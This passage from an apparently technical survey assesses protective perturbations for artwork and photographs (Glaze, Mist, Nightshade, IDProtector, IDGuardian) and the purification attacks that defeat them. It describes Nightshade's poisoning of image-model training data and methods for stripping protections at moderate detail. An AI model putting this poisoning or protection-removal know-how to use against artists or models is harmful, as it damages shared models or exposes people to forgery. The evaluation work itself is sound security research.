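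over the cloak $\delta$. The left-hand term pulls the features towards the copy. The other term costs nothing while the visible change, measured by LPIPS, stays within the budget $p$. With $p=0.05$, a cloak with an LPIPS distance of 0.04 pays no penalty and one at 0.07 pays $0.02\alpha$. Single pixels may therefore change a good deal, provided the picture as a whole looks much the same, whereas the photograph protections limit the change to every pixel.

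The original and the copy show the same scene, so their features differ mostly in style. An automatic captioning program still described the cloaked pictures correctly. An imitator who adds the artist's name to those captions trains the model to connect the name with the shifted style.

The shift toward the target style doesn't have to be complete, because image generators can blend styles. A realistic portrait with some of Van Gogh's thick brushstrokes fails to imitate either painter. Shan and colleagues advise artists to use the same target for all their works. This fits Park and colleagues' finding that, for faces, pushing every picture in one direction protected far better than just raising the training loss.

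### What artists thought of the imitations

Automatic scores are a poor measure of whether a picture passes for a particular artist's work, so Shan and colleagues asked artists. They surveyed 1,156 artists, 151 of whom also took a longer survey. The researchers imitated four working professionals, who lent unpublished pictures, and nine historical painters. For each case, at least ten participants looked at four originals and four imitations and rated Glaze's protection on a five-point scale.

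The table gives the share who called the protection successful or very successful, with $p=0.05$. DALL·E-mega is an open model with a different design from Stable Diffusion, and Scenario is a commercial service that trained models on uploaded pictures.

| Test | Without Glaze | With Glaze |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, working artists | 4.6% | 94.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, historical painters | 4.2% | 93.3% |
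| DALL·E-mega, working artists | 31.9% | 97.4% |
| Scenario, working artists | 6.2% | 92.5% |
| Imitator uses a different encoder | – | over 90% |
| Only a quarter of the works cloaked | – | 87.2% |

These effects are large, and the low figures for unprotected art show that participants did not simply approve of everything. The measure can mistake poor imitation for protection, as the DALL·E-mega row shows. That model imitates so badly that almost a third of the raters saw successful protection where there was none.

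The survey probably overstates Glaze's effectiveness a little because of who judged the images. Many of the judges heard of the survey through professional groups, including the Concept Art Association, which was raising money to fight AI art. Artists are also harder to fool than customers, so an imitation that an illustrator rejects may still satisfy someone who wants a cheap book cover. Several artists told the researchers that they could spot differences between originals and unprotected imitations, but doubted that the public would.

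Shan and colleagues also report that CLIP no longer placed 96% of the imitations in the artist's own genre. That figure deserves less weight because the developers, now called the Glaze Project, later found a flaw in a CLIP-based check in their web service. The check detected the new style well enough but did not measure how much of the original style remained, and sometimes the original was still visible. They dropped the check and set the strength of the cloak separately for each broad category of style.

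### When part of the work is already online

Most artists have years of uncloaked work on the web. In the test where only a quarter of the imitator's roughly 24 pictures were cloaked, 87.2% of raters still called the protection successful. Anti-DreamBooth's protection of photographs had almost vanished at the same proportion. The results differ partly because a deepfake only has to be recognizable, while a forged style has to convince over the whole picture.

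The test assumes that the imitator trains on old and new works together. Shan and colleagues concede that somebody can copy an established artist from pictures collected before Glaze existed. They reply that artists keep publishing new work and changing their style. More than 40% of those with work online expected to add at least a quarter of their current total each year. For an artist with 100 pictures online, that means at least 25 new ones, or 20% of the collection after a year. Most artists would take longer to reach that share. Of the 81% who said their style had changed over their careers, only half were less worried about theft of their older style. Glaze is therefore most useful to artists who are early in their careers or whose new work looks different from their old work.

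Glaze blocks a model from learning a new style, so it gives little or no protection to styles that the base model can already produce. The Glaze Project gives Van Gogh, impressionism and popular kinds of anime as examples.

### AdvDM and Mist

Other cloaks do not separate style from content. *Adversarial Example Does Good* (2023) introduced AdvDM, which raises the denoising loss on the artwork, as Anti-DreamBooth does on photographs, but keeps the surrogate model's weights fixed. Its experiments used a latent diffusion model, paintings from the WikiArt collection and photographs from LSUN. The perturbation budget was 8/255, reached over 40 steps of at most 1/255 each.

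A high loss says little about what the imitation will look like. *Mist* (2023) therefore adds a second aim, which is to pull the artwork's latent towards that of a chosen target picture $y$. With $E$ for the encoder and $w$ for the weight of the denoising loss $L$, averaged over random noise levels, Mist maximizes

$$w\,\mathbb{E}\left[L(\theta,x+\delta)\right]-\lVert E(x+\delta)-E(y)\rVert_2 .$$

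They were combined because earlier perturbations tended to work against only one kind of misuse. PhotoGuard's, for instance, hindered editing but failed against Textual Inversion. The combination worked against DreamBooth, Textual Inversion and image-to-image editing, though the result depended heavily on the target picture.

Mist uses the same target for every artwork, while Glaze makes a new one for each. Mist's approach is simpler, and it suits an artist who is happy for imitations to come out ruined. Someone imitating Glaze-protected art may get a usable picture in the wrong style. Either outcome is enough to protect the artist's income.

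### Nightshade and the base model

Nightshade, from the same Chicago laboratory as Glaze, damages models whose developers train on scraped pictures, and any benefit to the individual artist is indirect. Glaze is meant for cases where someone fine-tunes a model at home on one illustrator's work.

Nightshade works much like Glaze, but it disguises a picture's subject instead of its style. For example, a picture of a dog still looks like a dog and keeps the caption "dog", but Nightshade moves its features towards those of a cat. A model that trains on enough such pictures starts to draw cats when users ask for dogs. The Glaze Project's *Nightshade Software User Guide* explains that all poisoned pictures of one subject should move towards the same substitute, so the program asks the artist to confirm a one-word tag for the main thing in the picture.

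Earlier poisoning attacks needed to control close to 20% of the training data, which is impractical when the dataset contains billions of images. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Nightshade*, observed that a model may be trained on only thousands of examples of any one concept. If 100 of 2,000 pictures of a concept are poisoned, they make up 5% of the training data for that concept, however large the rest of the dataset is.

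They tested four models: a small latent diffusion model trained from scratch (LD-CC), Stable Diffusion 2, SDXL and DeepFloyd. About 100 poisoned pictures were enough to take over a concept, and the damage spread to related words. When they poisoned 250 concepts, or 25,000 pictures at 100 per concept, SDXL also became worse at prompts unrelated to any of them. Ben Zhao, the laboratory's head, says in University of Chicago Magazine's *Poisoning the machine* that a model is useless once 500 concepts are poisoned.

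A hundred poisoned pictures may not be enough against a model trained from scratch. The three larger models were poisoned during a further round of training on about 100,000 clean pictures. A company that trains from scratch on hundreds of millions may have far more clean pictures of a common subject such as dogs, which would dilute the 100 poisoned ones. Nightshade is most likely to work on rarer subjects and against companies that keep updating an existing model with newly scraped pictures.

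### Using the tools

Zhao counted five million Glaze downloads after 21 months, and University of Chicago Magazine later reported almost seven million. DevX's *University of Chicago lab protects artists* reports more than 1.6 million for Nightshade. Added to the later Glaze figure, this roughly matches the nearly nine million downloads for both tools reported in a French article, *Empoisonner les données d'une IA est-il un crime*. These figures do not show how many people use the tools regularly or how much art on the web is cloaked.

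The original Glaze took 1.2 minutes per picture on a fast graphics card and 7.3 minutes on an ordinary processor. According to CG Channel's *The Glaze Project releases anti-AI ‘style cloaking’ tool Glaze 2.0*, the second version ran more than five times as fast on recent Macs and about 50% faster elsewhere. VentureBeat's *Glaze 2 new version of anti AI scraping tool for artists launches* reports that Glaze 2.0 also targeted newer models, including SDXL. The Glaze Project released version 2.1 in response to a published attack, and its *Glaze and Nightshade* page now offers version 2.2 for Windows, with support for the latest Nvidia cards. Nightshade is slower, and without a graphics card, a 20-minute job can stretch to five hours if other large programs are open.

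The developers had expected artists to own desktop computers, but many worked on tablets, phones or old machines. They set up WebGlaze, a free service that cloaks pictures on a university server and then deletes them. Each user needs an invitation, because the team checks that applicants are human artists who don't use generative AI. The Decoder reports that after Meta announced plans to train on its users' data, some artists waited weeks or months for access.

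A cloak is hard to see in oil paint and dense texture but shows clearly on flat colours and smooth backgrounds. The Glaze Project lists this among the tool's limits and says that version 2.0 improved it. *My Issues with Glaze* (2024), a blog post, describes trying the program in three ways on a character drawing and reports that the cloak was either obvious or "completely" ruined the picture.

In the survey, more than 92% of artists were willing to post art cloaked at the standard strength, and almost a third accepted cloaking strong enough for anyone to see. But they judged three randomly chosen pairs of pictures. A cartoonist with a pale, flat style may well decide differently about their own work, and turning the strength down will weaken the protection.

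Other artists benefit because the tools let them keep showing their work. Over half of the surveyed artists who posted work online expected to remove some of it or post less because of AI, and many of them thought this would hurt their careers. The fantasy illustrator Karla Ortiz, who advised the Glaze team and is a plaintiff in a lawsuit against AI companies, told DevX that the tools let her post pictures, which she needs to do to find jobs. Scientific American reports that the tools gave an artist called Zakuga some peace of mind, though experts warned that they are not a long-term solution.

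Glaze's developers call it "not a permanent solution" and warn that a future algorithm could expose art that is safe today. In their own tests, protection stayed above 85% against people who knew how Glaze works, but outside researchers have since had more success defeating it, as the next section describes. Some of those researchers, Hönig, Rando, Carlini and Tramèr, doubt that artists should rely on such tools. The Glaze Project takes them to mean that imperfect protection is worse than none, and answers that people use virus scanners and spam filters without expecting perfection.

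Updating a cloak is only partly like updating a virus scanner. An updated scanner protects a computer from then on, but an updated cloak can't protect pictures that imitators have already saved. Artists who understand this can still benefit from a cloak that works for a few years, but it may leave artists worse off if it leads them to post work they would otherwise have kept private.

### Is poisoning fair?

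Glaze disrupts attempts to copy one person's work. Nightshade can also affect everyone who uses the damaged model, including people who have never heard of the artist. Breen reports in *This Free Tool 'Poisons' AI Models* that some people liken Nightshade to illegal hacking, and DailyAI reports a similar comparison to a cyberattack.

Zhao and his colleagues defend Nightshade as a way to enforce copyright. Website owners can ask crawlers to stay away, but companies can ignore the request without penalty. Nightshade makes each picture taken without permission slightly more expensive to train on. *New Nightshade Tool Makes Art Into Poison for Generative AI Image Engines* (2024) quotes the developers as saying that the goal is "not to break models, but to increase the cost of training on unlicensed ...". Licensing should then look cheaper by comparison. The Week's *Nightshade* reports that Zhao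 has also likened the tool to putting hot sauce in a lunch that a colleague keeps stealing.

TRT World's *Artists employ tech weapons against AI copycats* reports that the illustrator Paloma McClain started using Glaze after learning that several models had trained on her art. She expects Nightshade to have a noticeable effect if enough artists take part. In the same report, Jordan Meyer of the company Spawning says that the best solution would be consent and payment for all training data. Spawning also makes software that lets websites taint the data that mass downloaders collect by sending them the wrong pictures.

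The harder case is a developer who takes pictures lawfully without asking. European Union law, for example, allows research organizations to mine works they can lawfully access, and copyright owners cannot opt out. A university group could therefore follow every rule and still end up with a damaged model.

Still, artists who post a picture have no obligation to make it good for training. They may shrink it or add a watermark, which also makes it less useful, and a developer who pays for a licence can ask for the clean original. Nightshade differs because it is concealed. Anyone who wants the picture can see a watermark, but Nightshade's user guide advises against labelling poisoned pictures because developers would filter them out.

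That advice does not fit easily with the aim of discouraging scraping. If artists only wanted to keep their own pictures out of a dataset, a label that led developers to discard those pictures would achieve this. Secrecy makes sense if the aim is to make all scraping risky, including the scraping of other people's art. That goal is more ambitious and harder to call self-defence, although artists who have seen companies ignore their requests have some reason to doubt that a label would work.

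HubSpot's *Poisoning your enemies is generally frowned upon* finds no direct precedent on whether damaging a model in this way is legal. It also suggests that developers might find it cheaper to avoid poisoned pictures than to repair them, so Nightshade would work as a "do not scrape" sign. That depends on how hard the pictures are to repair, and PCtipp's *Schutz gegen KI-generierte Kunst überlistet* reports that a research tool called LightShed detects and removes such perturbations, with 99.98% accuracy on Nightshade. A company with a similar tool could clean the pictures and train on them anyway.

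## How well protective perturbations hold up

Anyone who perturbs a picture has to commit to one version of it before publication. Strangers can save that version and keep it for years, while the methods for training on it or editing it go on improving. Let $s(a)$ measure how well one protected picture holds up against a method $a$, and let $A_t$ be the set of methods known at time $t$. Against someone who picks the best method available, the protection is only as good as

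$$S_t=\min_{a\in A_t}s(a).$$

The set of known methods only grows, so $S_t$ can fall but never rise. If a picture scores 0.9 against every method known in 2023 but 0.3 against one published in 2024, its $S_t$ is at most 0.3 from then on.

Updating Glaze helps only with new pictures. Suppose an illustrator posted two cloaked works a month from Glaze's release in March 2023 until June 2024, when a team from ETH Zurich and Google DeepMind published an attack on it. About 30 works with an older cloak would then be online, and the team needed only 18 per artist. Even if the illustrator cloaked the files again, copies in web archives would keep the old cloak.

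### Where protection gets lost

Some protection is lost even without an attacker, because websites often compress and resize uploads. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (Zhao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which ordinary JPEG compression was enough to get around protections. Tools differ, however, and Shan and colleagues found that Glaze survived simple smoothing of the pixels.

A model unlike the surrogate can also weaken a perturbation. In 2,100 tasks, Zhao and colleagues tested six protections against editing after purifying the pictures with models that differed from the surrogate. Their stronger method brought the edits 3 to 6 decibels closer to edits of the original picture, cutting the squared error by between a half and three quarters. They point out that a user could have a similar effect by accident, by editing a picture with a different model from the one the defender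 had in mind.

Attackers can change the training as well as the pictures. *Rethinking and Red-Teaming Protective Perturbation in Personalized Diffusion Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) combines purification with changes to training and generation, and reports clear improvements over earlier purification methods in tests on seven protections.

They also propose an explanation for why perturbations work. Random noise of the same strength does not hinder fine-tuning, so the pattern must matter. In their tests, CLIP tended to place protected portraits closer to "noise" than to "person", and they argue that fine-tuning then ties the rare word that stands for the subject to the noise pattern instead of the face.

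Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CAT*, trace the problem to the autoencoder. With nine protections, protecting a photograph moved its latent further from the original's than adding random noise of the same size did. The denoising network could learn these distorted latents about as well as normal ones. The two explanations are compatible, since a distorted latent could cause the noise pattern. But if the damage is mainly in the autoencoder, an attacker who controls the weights can try to repair that component.

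After Peng and colleagues retrained the autoencoder, face similarity rose for all nine protections (from 0.160 to 0.572 for Mist on CelebA-HQ). The test covered only five people from each of two collections. Its score tables include no model trained on unprotected photographs, so they show a large loss of protection but not whether any remained.

### What human raters saw

*Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) relied on human raters, as the Glaze survey had. The researchers protected 18 works by each of ten artists, five historical and five contemporary, with Glaze 1.1.1, Mist or Anti-DreamBooth. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the protected works, either directly or after applying one of four countermeasures, and separately on the unprotected originals.

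For each of ten prompts, five raters from Amazon Mechanical Turk compared an image from a model trained on protected art with one from the model trained on the originals. With real works by the artist shown for reference, they chose the image with the higher quality and, separately, the one that better fit the artist's style. The model trained on protected art would win about 50% of the votes if the protection had no effect, and almost none if it worked perfectly.

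| Protection | No countermeasure, quality | No countermeasure, style | Strongest single attack, quality | Strongest single attack, style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-DreamBooth | 11.6% | 21.8% | 45.0% | 44.0% |
| Glaze | 22.2% | 30.8% | 39.4% | 41.6% |
| Mist | 9.0% | 19.4% | 42.8% | 44.2% |

Glaze gave the weakest protection against a forger who did nothing to get around it. Shan and colleagues had reported that imitation failed in 4% of cases without Glaze and succeeded in 6% with it. An imitation of Glaze-protected art can beat an imitation of unprotected art only if the first succeeds or the second fails, so by those figures it should win at most 10% of the votes.

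Hönig and colleagues attribute the gap to small differences in fine-tuning. The code that the Glaze team sent them used Stable Diffusion 1.5, although the Glaze paper reports version 2.1. It also imitated unprotected art less well than the standard script Hönig and colleagues used. Part of Glaze's success in the original survey may therefore have come from a weak imitation method.

The strongest attack brought all three protections close to 50%, using only techniques that were available before the protections came out. The protections still had some effect, especially Glaze. Each percentage in the table is based on 500 votes, so chance alone is very unlikely to turn a true 50% into 40%.

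The paper's claim that imitations from protected art can match those from originals relies partly on a "best of four" score, which counts only the attack that raters liked best for each prompt. This score was between 51% and 62%. Choosing the winner afterwards raises the score even if the attacks don't differ. If each attack were as good as training on the originals, and every vote were an independent coin toss, the best of four would average about 72%. A forger can try several methods and keep the best picture, but so can someone who has the unprotected originals.

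Averages also hide large differences between artists. With quality and style combined, the strongest attack on Glaze received 21% of the votes for one contemporary artist and 56% for another. The first artist was also hard to imitate from unprotected work, so Glaze may explain only part of the low percentage. With 50 votes per artist on each question, chance can easily shift an artist's percentage on one question by seven points.

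In *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (2023), the Glaze team answered an earlier purification method. According to Hönig and colleagues, the team objected to the use of automatic scores and to the method's poor results on artists whose styles the base model had not already learned well. In Hönig and colleagues' own study, the strongest attack did about as well on contemporary artists (43.5%) as on historical ones (42.2%).

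The raters were probably less discerning than the artists who judged Glaze in the original survey. In a pilot, their answers were barely better than chance, so Hönig and colleagues added training and excluded those who failed more than a fifth of the control questions. They had wanted to recruit artists, but most they approached were reluctant to join a study of the tools' weaknesses. Lay raters' judgments are still relevant because many of an illustrator's customers are not artists.

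### The Glaze team's reply and updates

Hönig and colleagues told the developers about their results before publication. In its reply, the Glaze Project confirmed that the strongest attack had a significant effect on version 1 and some effect on version 2.0. It objected that removing the cloak also removes details of the original art, particularly in faces, textured works and high-contrast pictures. It agreed that art with flat colours and little texture is more vulnerable.

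The evidence for this objection is mixed. Hönig and colleagues applied the same processing to unprotected originals, and raters preferred the processed version 50% of the time for quality and 48.3% for style. That test covered two works by each of six artists, too few to rule out damage to particular textures. However, the Glaze Project based its first tests on its own version of the attack and later acknowledged that the original code produced better-looking images.

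Updates have not clearly settled the matter. Hönig and colleagues repeated part of their study on Glaze 2.0 and a new version of Mist, with one artist who draws in a cartoon style, and found that neither resisted the strongest attack any better. The Glaze Project then released version 2.1 with what it called "short term tweaks", and promised a stronger update later. It reports that 2.1 protects better than earlier versions, citing its own tests and sample images.

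Independent evidence on version 2.1 is thin. Hönig and colleagues write that this version protects against the specific attacks they described, but they report no test of it. *GLEAN* (2024), which presents another method for removing perturbations, refers only to the version's "claimed" greater resistance. Peng and colleagues ran Glaze at maximum strength and found that retraining the autoencoder raised face similarity from 0.363 to 0.610 on CelebA-HQ. One of their tables labels the tool "GLAZE2", which suggests an unspecified 2.x version. They also tested it on faces, which Glaze is not meant to protect.

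### Raised costs and false confidence

The value of partial protection depends on who is trying to defeat it. Someone who downloads an artist's pictures and runs a standard script may well give up after seeing poor results. With no countermeasure, imitations of Mist-protected art won only about 14% of the votes, averaged over quality and style. These studies evaluate only the pictures, so they don't show how many imitators would give up at that point.

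Attacking the protection takes a determined forger little extra effort. The strongest attack took 217 seconds per picture on a workstation graphics card, or about 65 minutes for 18 pictures. Fine-tuning took another 40 minutes. Kang and colleagues add that retraining a model to ignore a protection takes even less effort per picture, because the forger retrains it once and can then use it on any number of pictures.

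The same processing would be very expensive for a company that scrapes the web. At 217 seconds each, a billion pictures would take one graphics card almost 7,000 years. Shan and colleagues similarly point out that any filter for Nightshade has to process millions or billions of pictures. They add that if a company detects the poisoned pictures and leaves them out, the tool has still kept the artist's work out of the training data.

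Reliable detection considerably weakens the argument that purification takes too much computing time. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) identified 99.98% of Nightshade pictures with no false alarms on clean ones, and it also removes the perturbation. If one picture in 1,000 carries a perturbation, a company that can find them needs to purify only a million of the billion pictures. Even at the slower speed above, that would take one card about seven years, or 100 cards less than a month. At the reported detection rate, the company would miss about 200 poisoned pictures in a million, spread over many subjects, whereas Nightshade needed about 100 for a single concept in its own tests.

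The Glaze Project replies to such results that artists suffer harm every day, and that a tool can help them even if somebody breaks it later. It believes most artists understand this and will update their tools. Hönig and colleagues worry about artists who don't, since an insecure tool may lead them to release work they would otherwise hold back. The LightShed team shares this worry, and TU Darmstadt's *LightShed Presented at USENIX Security ’25* (2025) describes existing tools as offering "only a false sense of protection". Kang and colleagues likewise argue that overselling a protection harms users more than admitting how easily it breaks.

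Both sides can be right about different artists. Take some invented numbers, where a successful imitation costs an artist 100 and protection lowers the risk of it from 50% to 40%. An artist who would have posted anyway gains 10 on average. Another artist, for whom posting is worth only 10, would have stayed offline at a 50% risk. If that artist now believes the risk is 5% and posts, the expected loss is 40 − 10 = 30. With a share $m$ of such misled users, the tool does more harm than good when

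$$30m>10(1-m),$$

that is, when $m$ exceeds a quarter.

That share could be substantial, since many artists in the Glaze survey planned to post less because of AI. The tool's makers hoped to bring such artists back, but whether this helps or harms them depends on how well the protection works. It is probably best to decide whether to post as if the tool did not exist, and then use it anyway if the visible changes are acceptable. This applies even more to photographs, since one convincing sexual deepfake may harm a person far more than one imitation of an illustration.

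### What a fair test needs

Developers should expect attackers to study a protection before choosing a method, so a fair test has to include attacks designed or adjusted after seeing it. Mist's developers tested purification, but Hönig and colleagues report that they used an outdated, low-resolution model and that a newer one worked much better. Outside testers also need access to the tool's settings. Glaze's developers declined to share their code, so Hönig and colleagues could not give Glaze exactly the same perturbation budget as the other tools. Keeping the code private may slow some attackers, but anyone can download the program and study what it does to pictures.

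Human raters should compare imitations of protected art with imitations of the unprotected originals, as they did in that study. Otherwise a model's poor imitation can be mistaken for protection, as happened with DALL·E-mega in the Glaze survey. Ideally, the raters would include both artists and ordinary buyers.

Tests should include some attacker models that the protection's developers did not use. Even the study by Hönig and colleagues favored the protections in this respect, because Stable Diffusion 2.1 has the same encoder as the earlier versions for which developers had optimized their perturbations. Each new model also needs its own test without protection, which HAA's results on FLUX lacked.

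Evaluations should report results for individual artists or people as well as the average. Ye and colleagues found that, even without protection, the visible quality of generated faces depended strongly on the quality of the training photographs, with a correlation of 0.615 across 50 people. Measuring one artist's protection to within about five percentage points takes roughly 400 votes, for instance from five raters on each of 80 pairs of images. At the 30 seconds per pair and 16 dollars an hour that Hönig and colleagues budgeted, each combination of protection and attack would cost about 53 dollars per artist to test. The developers of a tool with millions of downloads could afford this test before each release and then warn the artists whose kind of work the tool protects badly.

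## Copying a face from one photograph without fine-tuning

With a zero-shot encoder, an image generator can copy a face from one photograph without any fine-tuning by the user, whereas DreamBooth needs several photographs and a new round of fine-tuning for each person. The encoder's developers have already trained it on millions of pictures, so it can extract the features of an unfamiliar face and pass them to the generator within seconds. Most of the defences described so far interfere with fine-tuning, so they have little effect on this method.

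### How the features reach the generator

Stable Diffusion originally took its instructions only from text. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *IP-Adapter*, gave it a second input for pictures. CLIP's image encoder condenses the reference picture into one vector, and a small network expands this into four vectors of the same length as the text vectors. IP-Adapter places a new cross-attention layer for the picture next to each existing one for text, and the U-Net adds the two results:

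$$Z=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V+\lambda\,\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK'^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V' .$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the same as in the original model. Two new matrices per layer compute $K'$ and $V'$ from the reference picture, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the picture influences the output. At $\lambda=0$ the model behaves like the original. Training changed only the roughly 22 million added parameters, so the adapter also works on other models fine-tuned from the same base.

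CLIP's features mostly describe composition, style and colour, so images generated from them only weakly resemble a particular person. *InstantID* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) therefore takes its features from a face-recognition network, which is built to tell people apart. It also adds a component, IdentityNet, which takes the positions of the eyes, nose and mouth corners as input and uses the face features in place of a text prompt. Training took 48 data-centre processors and about 60 million pictures, but the developers had to do it only once. According to the paper, the likeness from one photograph can match or exceed that of a LoRA trained on several.

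Other methods vary the same design. *PhotoMaker* (2023) combines several photographs of a person into one "stacked" set of features. If the photographs show different people, it produces a blend. *PuLID* (2024) uses a face-recognition network together with a version of CLIP, and adds two terms to the usual training loss. One rewards a close match between the generated and the real face, and the other keeps the inserted identity from changing the rest of the picture.

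### Editors that accept a reference picture

Newer generators need no add-on. FLUX.1 Kontext (2025) encodes the reference photo with its autoencoder and puts the resulting tokens in the same sequence as those of the image it is generating, so its attention layers can use both. Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Edit also passes the reference photo through a vision-language model, which supplies information about what the photo shows.

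The survey *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026) distinguishes between defences against extracting a reusable identity and defences against modifying a particular picture. Editors of this kind can do both, so a protected photograph should be tested against both uses. The defence studies below give no identity scores for newer open models such as FLUX.2 and Qwen Image 2.1, so it is unclear how well those models preserve a face or how much a perturbation would reduce the likeness.

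### Why earlier protections have little effect

Anti-DreamBooth and similar tools choose a perturbation that raises a fine-tuning loss, and there is no strong reason to expect it to disturb a face encoder too. As with a training loss, a perturbation aimed at the encoder changes its similarity score by roughly $\eta\sum_j|s_j|$, where $\eta$ is the size of the change to each colour value and $s_j$ is the score's slope for value $j$. If a perturbation of the same size is aimed at something else and its directions are unrelated to the $s_j$, most of its effects on the score cancel. For $n$ values with similar slopes, the remaining effect is about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the effect of a perturbation aimed at the encoder, or about 1/887 for the 786,432 values in a 512 by 512 pixel picture.

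The directions are slightly related in practice, because networks trained on pictures share some features. Still, Jia, Miao and colleagues (2025) found in *DLADiff* that the gap is almost as wide as this reasoning suggests. They protected portraits with Mist, Anti-DreamBooth and two later methods, and the similarity between the face-recognition features before and after stayed between 0.95 and 0.97, where 1 means no change.

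Defences built into a model's weights target other ways of producing a person's likeness. IMMA works against fine-tuning, which isn't used here. PersGuard relies on a phrase that DreamBooth users put in their prompts, but a zero-shot encoder doesn't need that phrase. UCE rewrites the matrices that process a celebrity's name, whereas IP-Adapter adds its own matrices for the face.

These changes to the weights could still spoil the result by accident. For instance, IMMA alters the original cross-attention layers, and IP-Adapter shares their queries. No published test appears to combine an erased or immunized model with an identity encoder. Such a test would take little compute, because it needs no training beyond the defence itself, and developers should run it before claiming that a model protects anyone's face.

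Erasing nudity from a model, or immunizing the model against learning it, may remain more useful. The encoder supplies a face, but the generator still has to draw the body, and a model that cannot draw nudity would be of limited use for a sexual deepfake. But attackers can use older models without this protection, and public adapters already exist for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL.

### IDProtector: one network for many photographs

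Song, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *IDProtector*, trained a network to produce a perturbation for any portrait in a single pass. It receives a small copy of the photograph and a mask showing where the face is, and its output is then enlarged to fit the original. The training loss is

$$L=\sum_i\alpha_i\cos(e_i,e_i')+\beta_1\lVert\delta\rVert_1+\beta_2\lVert\delta-\text{clip}_{\pm\epsilon}(\delta)\rVert_1 ,$$

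where $e_i$ and $e_i'$ are the features that pipeline $i$ extracts from the original and the protected photograph. Lowering the cosines moves the two sets of features apart. The other terms keep the perturbation $\delta$ small and discourage values beyond the budget $\epsilon$, which was 9/255 in the tests.

The sum covers four pipelines. Three of them, IP-Adapter, IP-Adapter Plus and PhotoMaker, use features from different versions or layers of CLIP. The fourth, InstantID, uses ArcFace, a face-recognition network. InstantID also rotates and crops each face to a standard position before extracting the features, and a small misalignment can weaken the perturbation. Song and colleagues therefore made small random changes to the alignment during training.

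The table shows the ArcFace similarity between the generated face and the person's original photograph for 50 test photographs from the CelebA collection. The method in the bottom row uses IDProtector's objective but optimizes each photograph separately.

| Protection | IP-Adapter | IP-Adapter Plus | PhotoMaker | InstantID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.176 | 0.240 | 0.265 | 0.775 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 0.155 | 0.222 | 0.255 | 0.753 |
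| PhotoGuard | 0.152 | 0.223 | 0.259 | 0.758 |
| SimAC | 0.162 | 0.217 | 0.253 | 0.752 |
| IDProtector | 0.060 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.231 |
| Optimized separately | 0.024 | 0.072 | 0.094 | −0.166 |

IDProtector clearly did better than the older tools, which hardly affected InstantID. But its score of 0.231 on InstantID is still higher than IP-Adapter's score without any protection, so a low score can also mean that the pipeline copies faces badly. Optimizing each photograph separately gave the best protection but took over an hour per photograph, compared with 0.17 seconds for IDProtector. Training IDProtector's network took ten days on four data-centre processors.

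The perturbation lowers image quality about as much as competing methods. At 32.2 decibels, pixel values typically change by just over 6 steps on the 0–255 scale. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the perturbation is not fully invisible. It withstood moderate JPEG compression, added noise, small geometric distortions and cropping of up to a fifth of the image. InstantID's similarity stayed between 0.22 and 0.25 in all these tests.

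Song and colleagues also tested the protection on eight generators that they had not used in training. With StoryMaker, similarity fell from 0.572 to 0.193. Several of these generators, including StoryMaker, also extract features with ArcFace, so the test is better evidence that the protection transfers to new generators than to new encoders. An adapter for FLUX scored only 0.054 even without protection, so there was little imitation to prevent.

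### A less favourable retest

*No Way To Steal My Face* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares IDProtector with its own method, IDGuardian, on seven pipelines, six of which appear below. The scores are similarities averaged over three face-recognition networks, so they are not directly comparable with the scores above.

| Pipeline | No protection | AdvDM | IDProtector | IDGuardian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
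| IP-Adapter | 0.382 | 0.286 | 0.291 | 0.036 |
| IP-Adapter Plus on SDXL | 0.582 | 0.398 | 0.425 | 0.126 |
| PhotoMaker | 0.327 | 0.227 | 0.240 | 0.142 |
| Infinite-ID | 0.675 | 0.542 | 0.603 | 0.444 |
| InfiniteYou on FLUX.1 | 0.673 | 0.563 | 0.541 | 0.301 |
| DreamBooth | 0.525 | 0.337 | 0.402 | 0.336 |

IDProtector cut IP-Adapter's similarity by 24% in Xiong and colleagues' test, compared with 66% in its developers' own test. It did slightly worse than AdvDM on every pipeline in the table except InfiniteYou, even though AdvDM was designed for artworks and targets a denoising loss. Older perturbations therefore sometimes work against encoders, particularly those based on CLIP. Xiong and colleagues have a competing method to promote, and they left out InstantID, where IDProtector had been most effective, but the drop from 66% to 24% is large enough to justify an independent test.

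IDGuardian changes each photograph so that its features in CLIP and in FaceNet, a face-recognition network, no longer resemble those of the original. It also runs IP-Adapter on SDXL with both versions of the face and uses the difference between the two noise predictions to steer the perturbation. This second step is odd because the predictions are in latent space, and the method enlarges three of the latent's channels and treats them as red, green and blue, although they are not color channels. Adding the step still lowered IP-Adapter's similarity from 0.175 to 0.036, and nobody has explained why.

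IDGuardian takes 47 seconds to protect a photograph and reduces image quality about as much as IDProtector does. Xiong and colleagues describe it as robust to JPEG compression, but the results vary by generator. Compression at a quality setting of 85 raised similarity only from 0.301 to 0.322 with InfiniteYou, but from 0.126 to 0.340 with IP-Adapter Plus on SDXL, which undoes nearly half of the protection. The purification method IMPRESS had a similar effect on that pipeline.

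DLADiff adds one perturbation against fine-tuning, then another against several face encoders, because computing them in the opposite order could erase the protection against the encoders. With InstantID, similarity was about 0.05 on CelebA-HQ, compared with 0.61 for photographs protected only against fine-tuning. Both pipelines in that test use a version of ArcFace, so the result does not show whether the protection works against CLIP-based encoders.

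DLADiff's image quality averages 35 decibels, which looks better than IDProtector's. But DLADiff may change the face more than this average suggests, because its two perturbations overlap there and can together move a colour value by up to 18 steps.

### Adapter Shield: a password for authorized use

A photographer or model may want to let one client generate new pictures from a photograph while blocking everyone else. *Adapter Shield* (Jia, Miao and colleagues, 2025) uses a password to do this. A small neural network, the encryptor, combines the photograph's features with the password to produce very different features. A perturbation added to the photograph then moves its features towards the encrypted ones. An authorized user extracts the features from the protected photograph, restores them with a decryptor and the same password, and gives the result to the generator.

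The perturbation $\delta$ has to work for every encoder at once, so it minimizes

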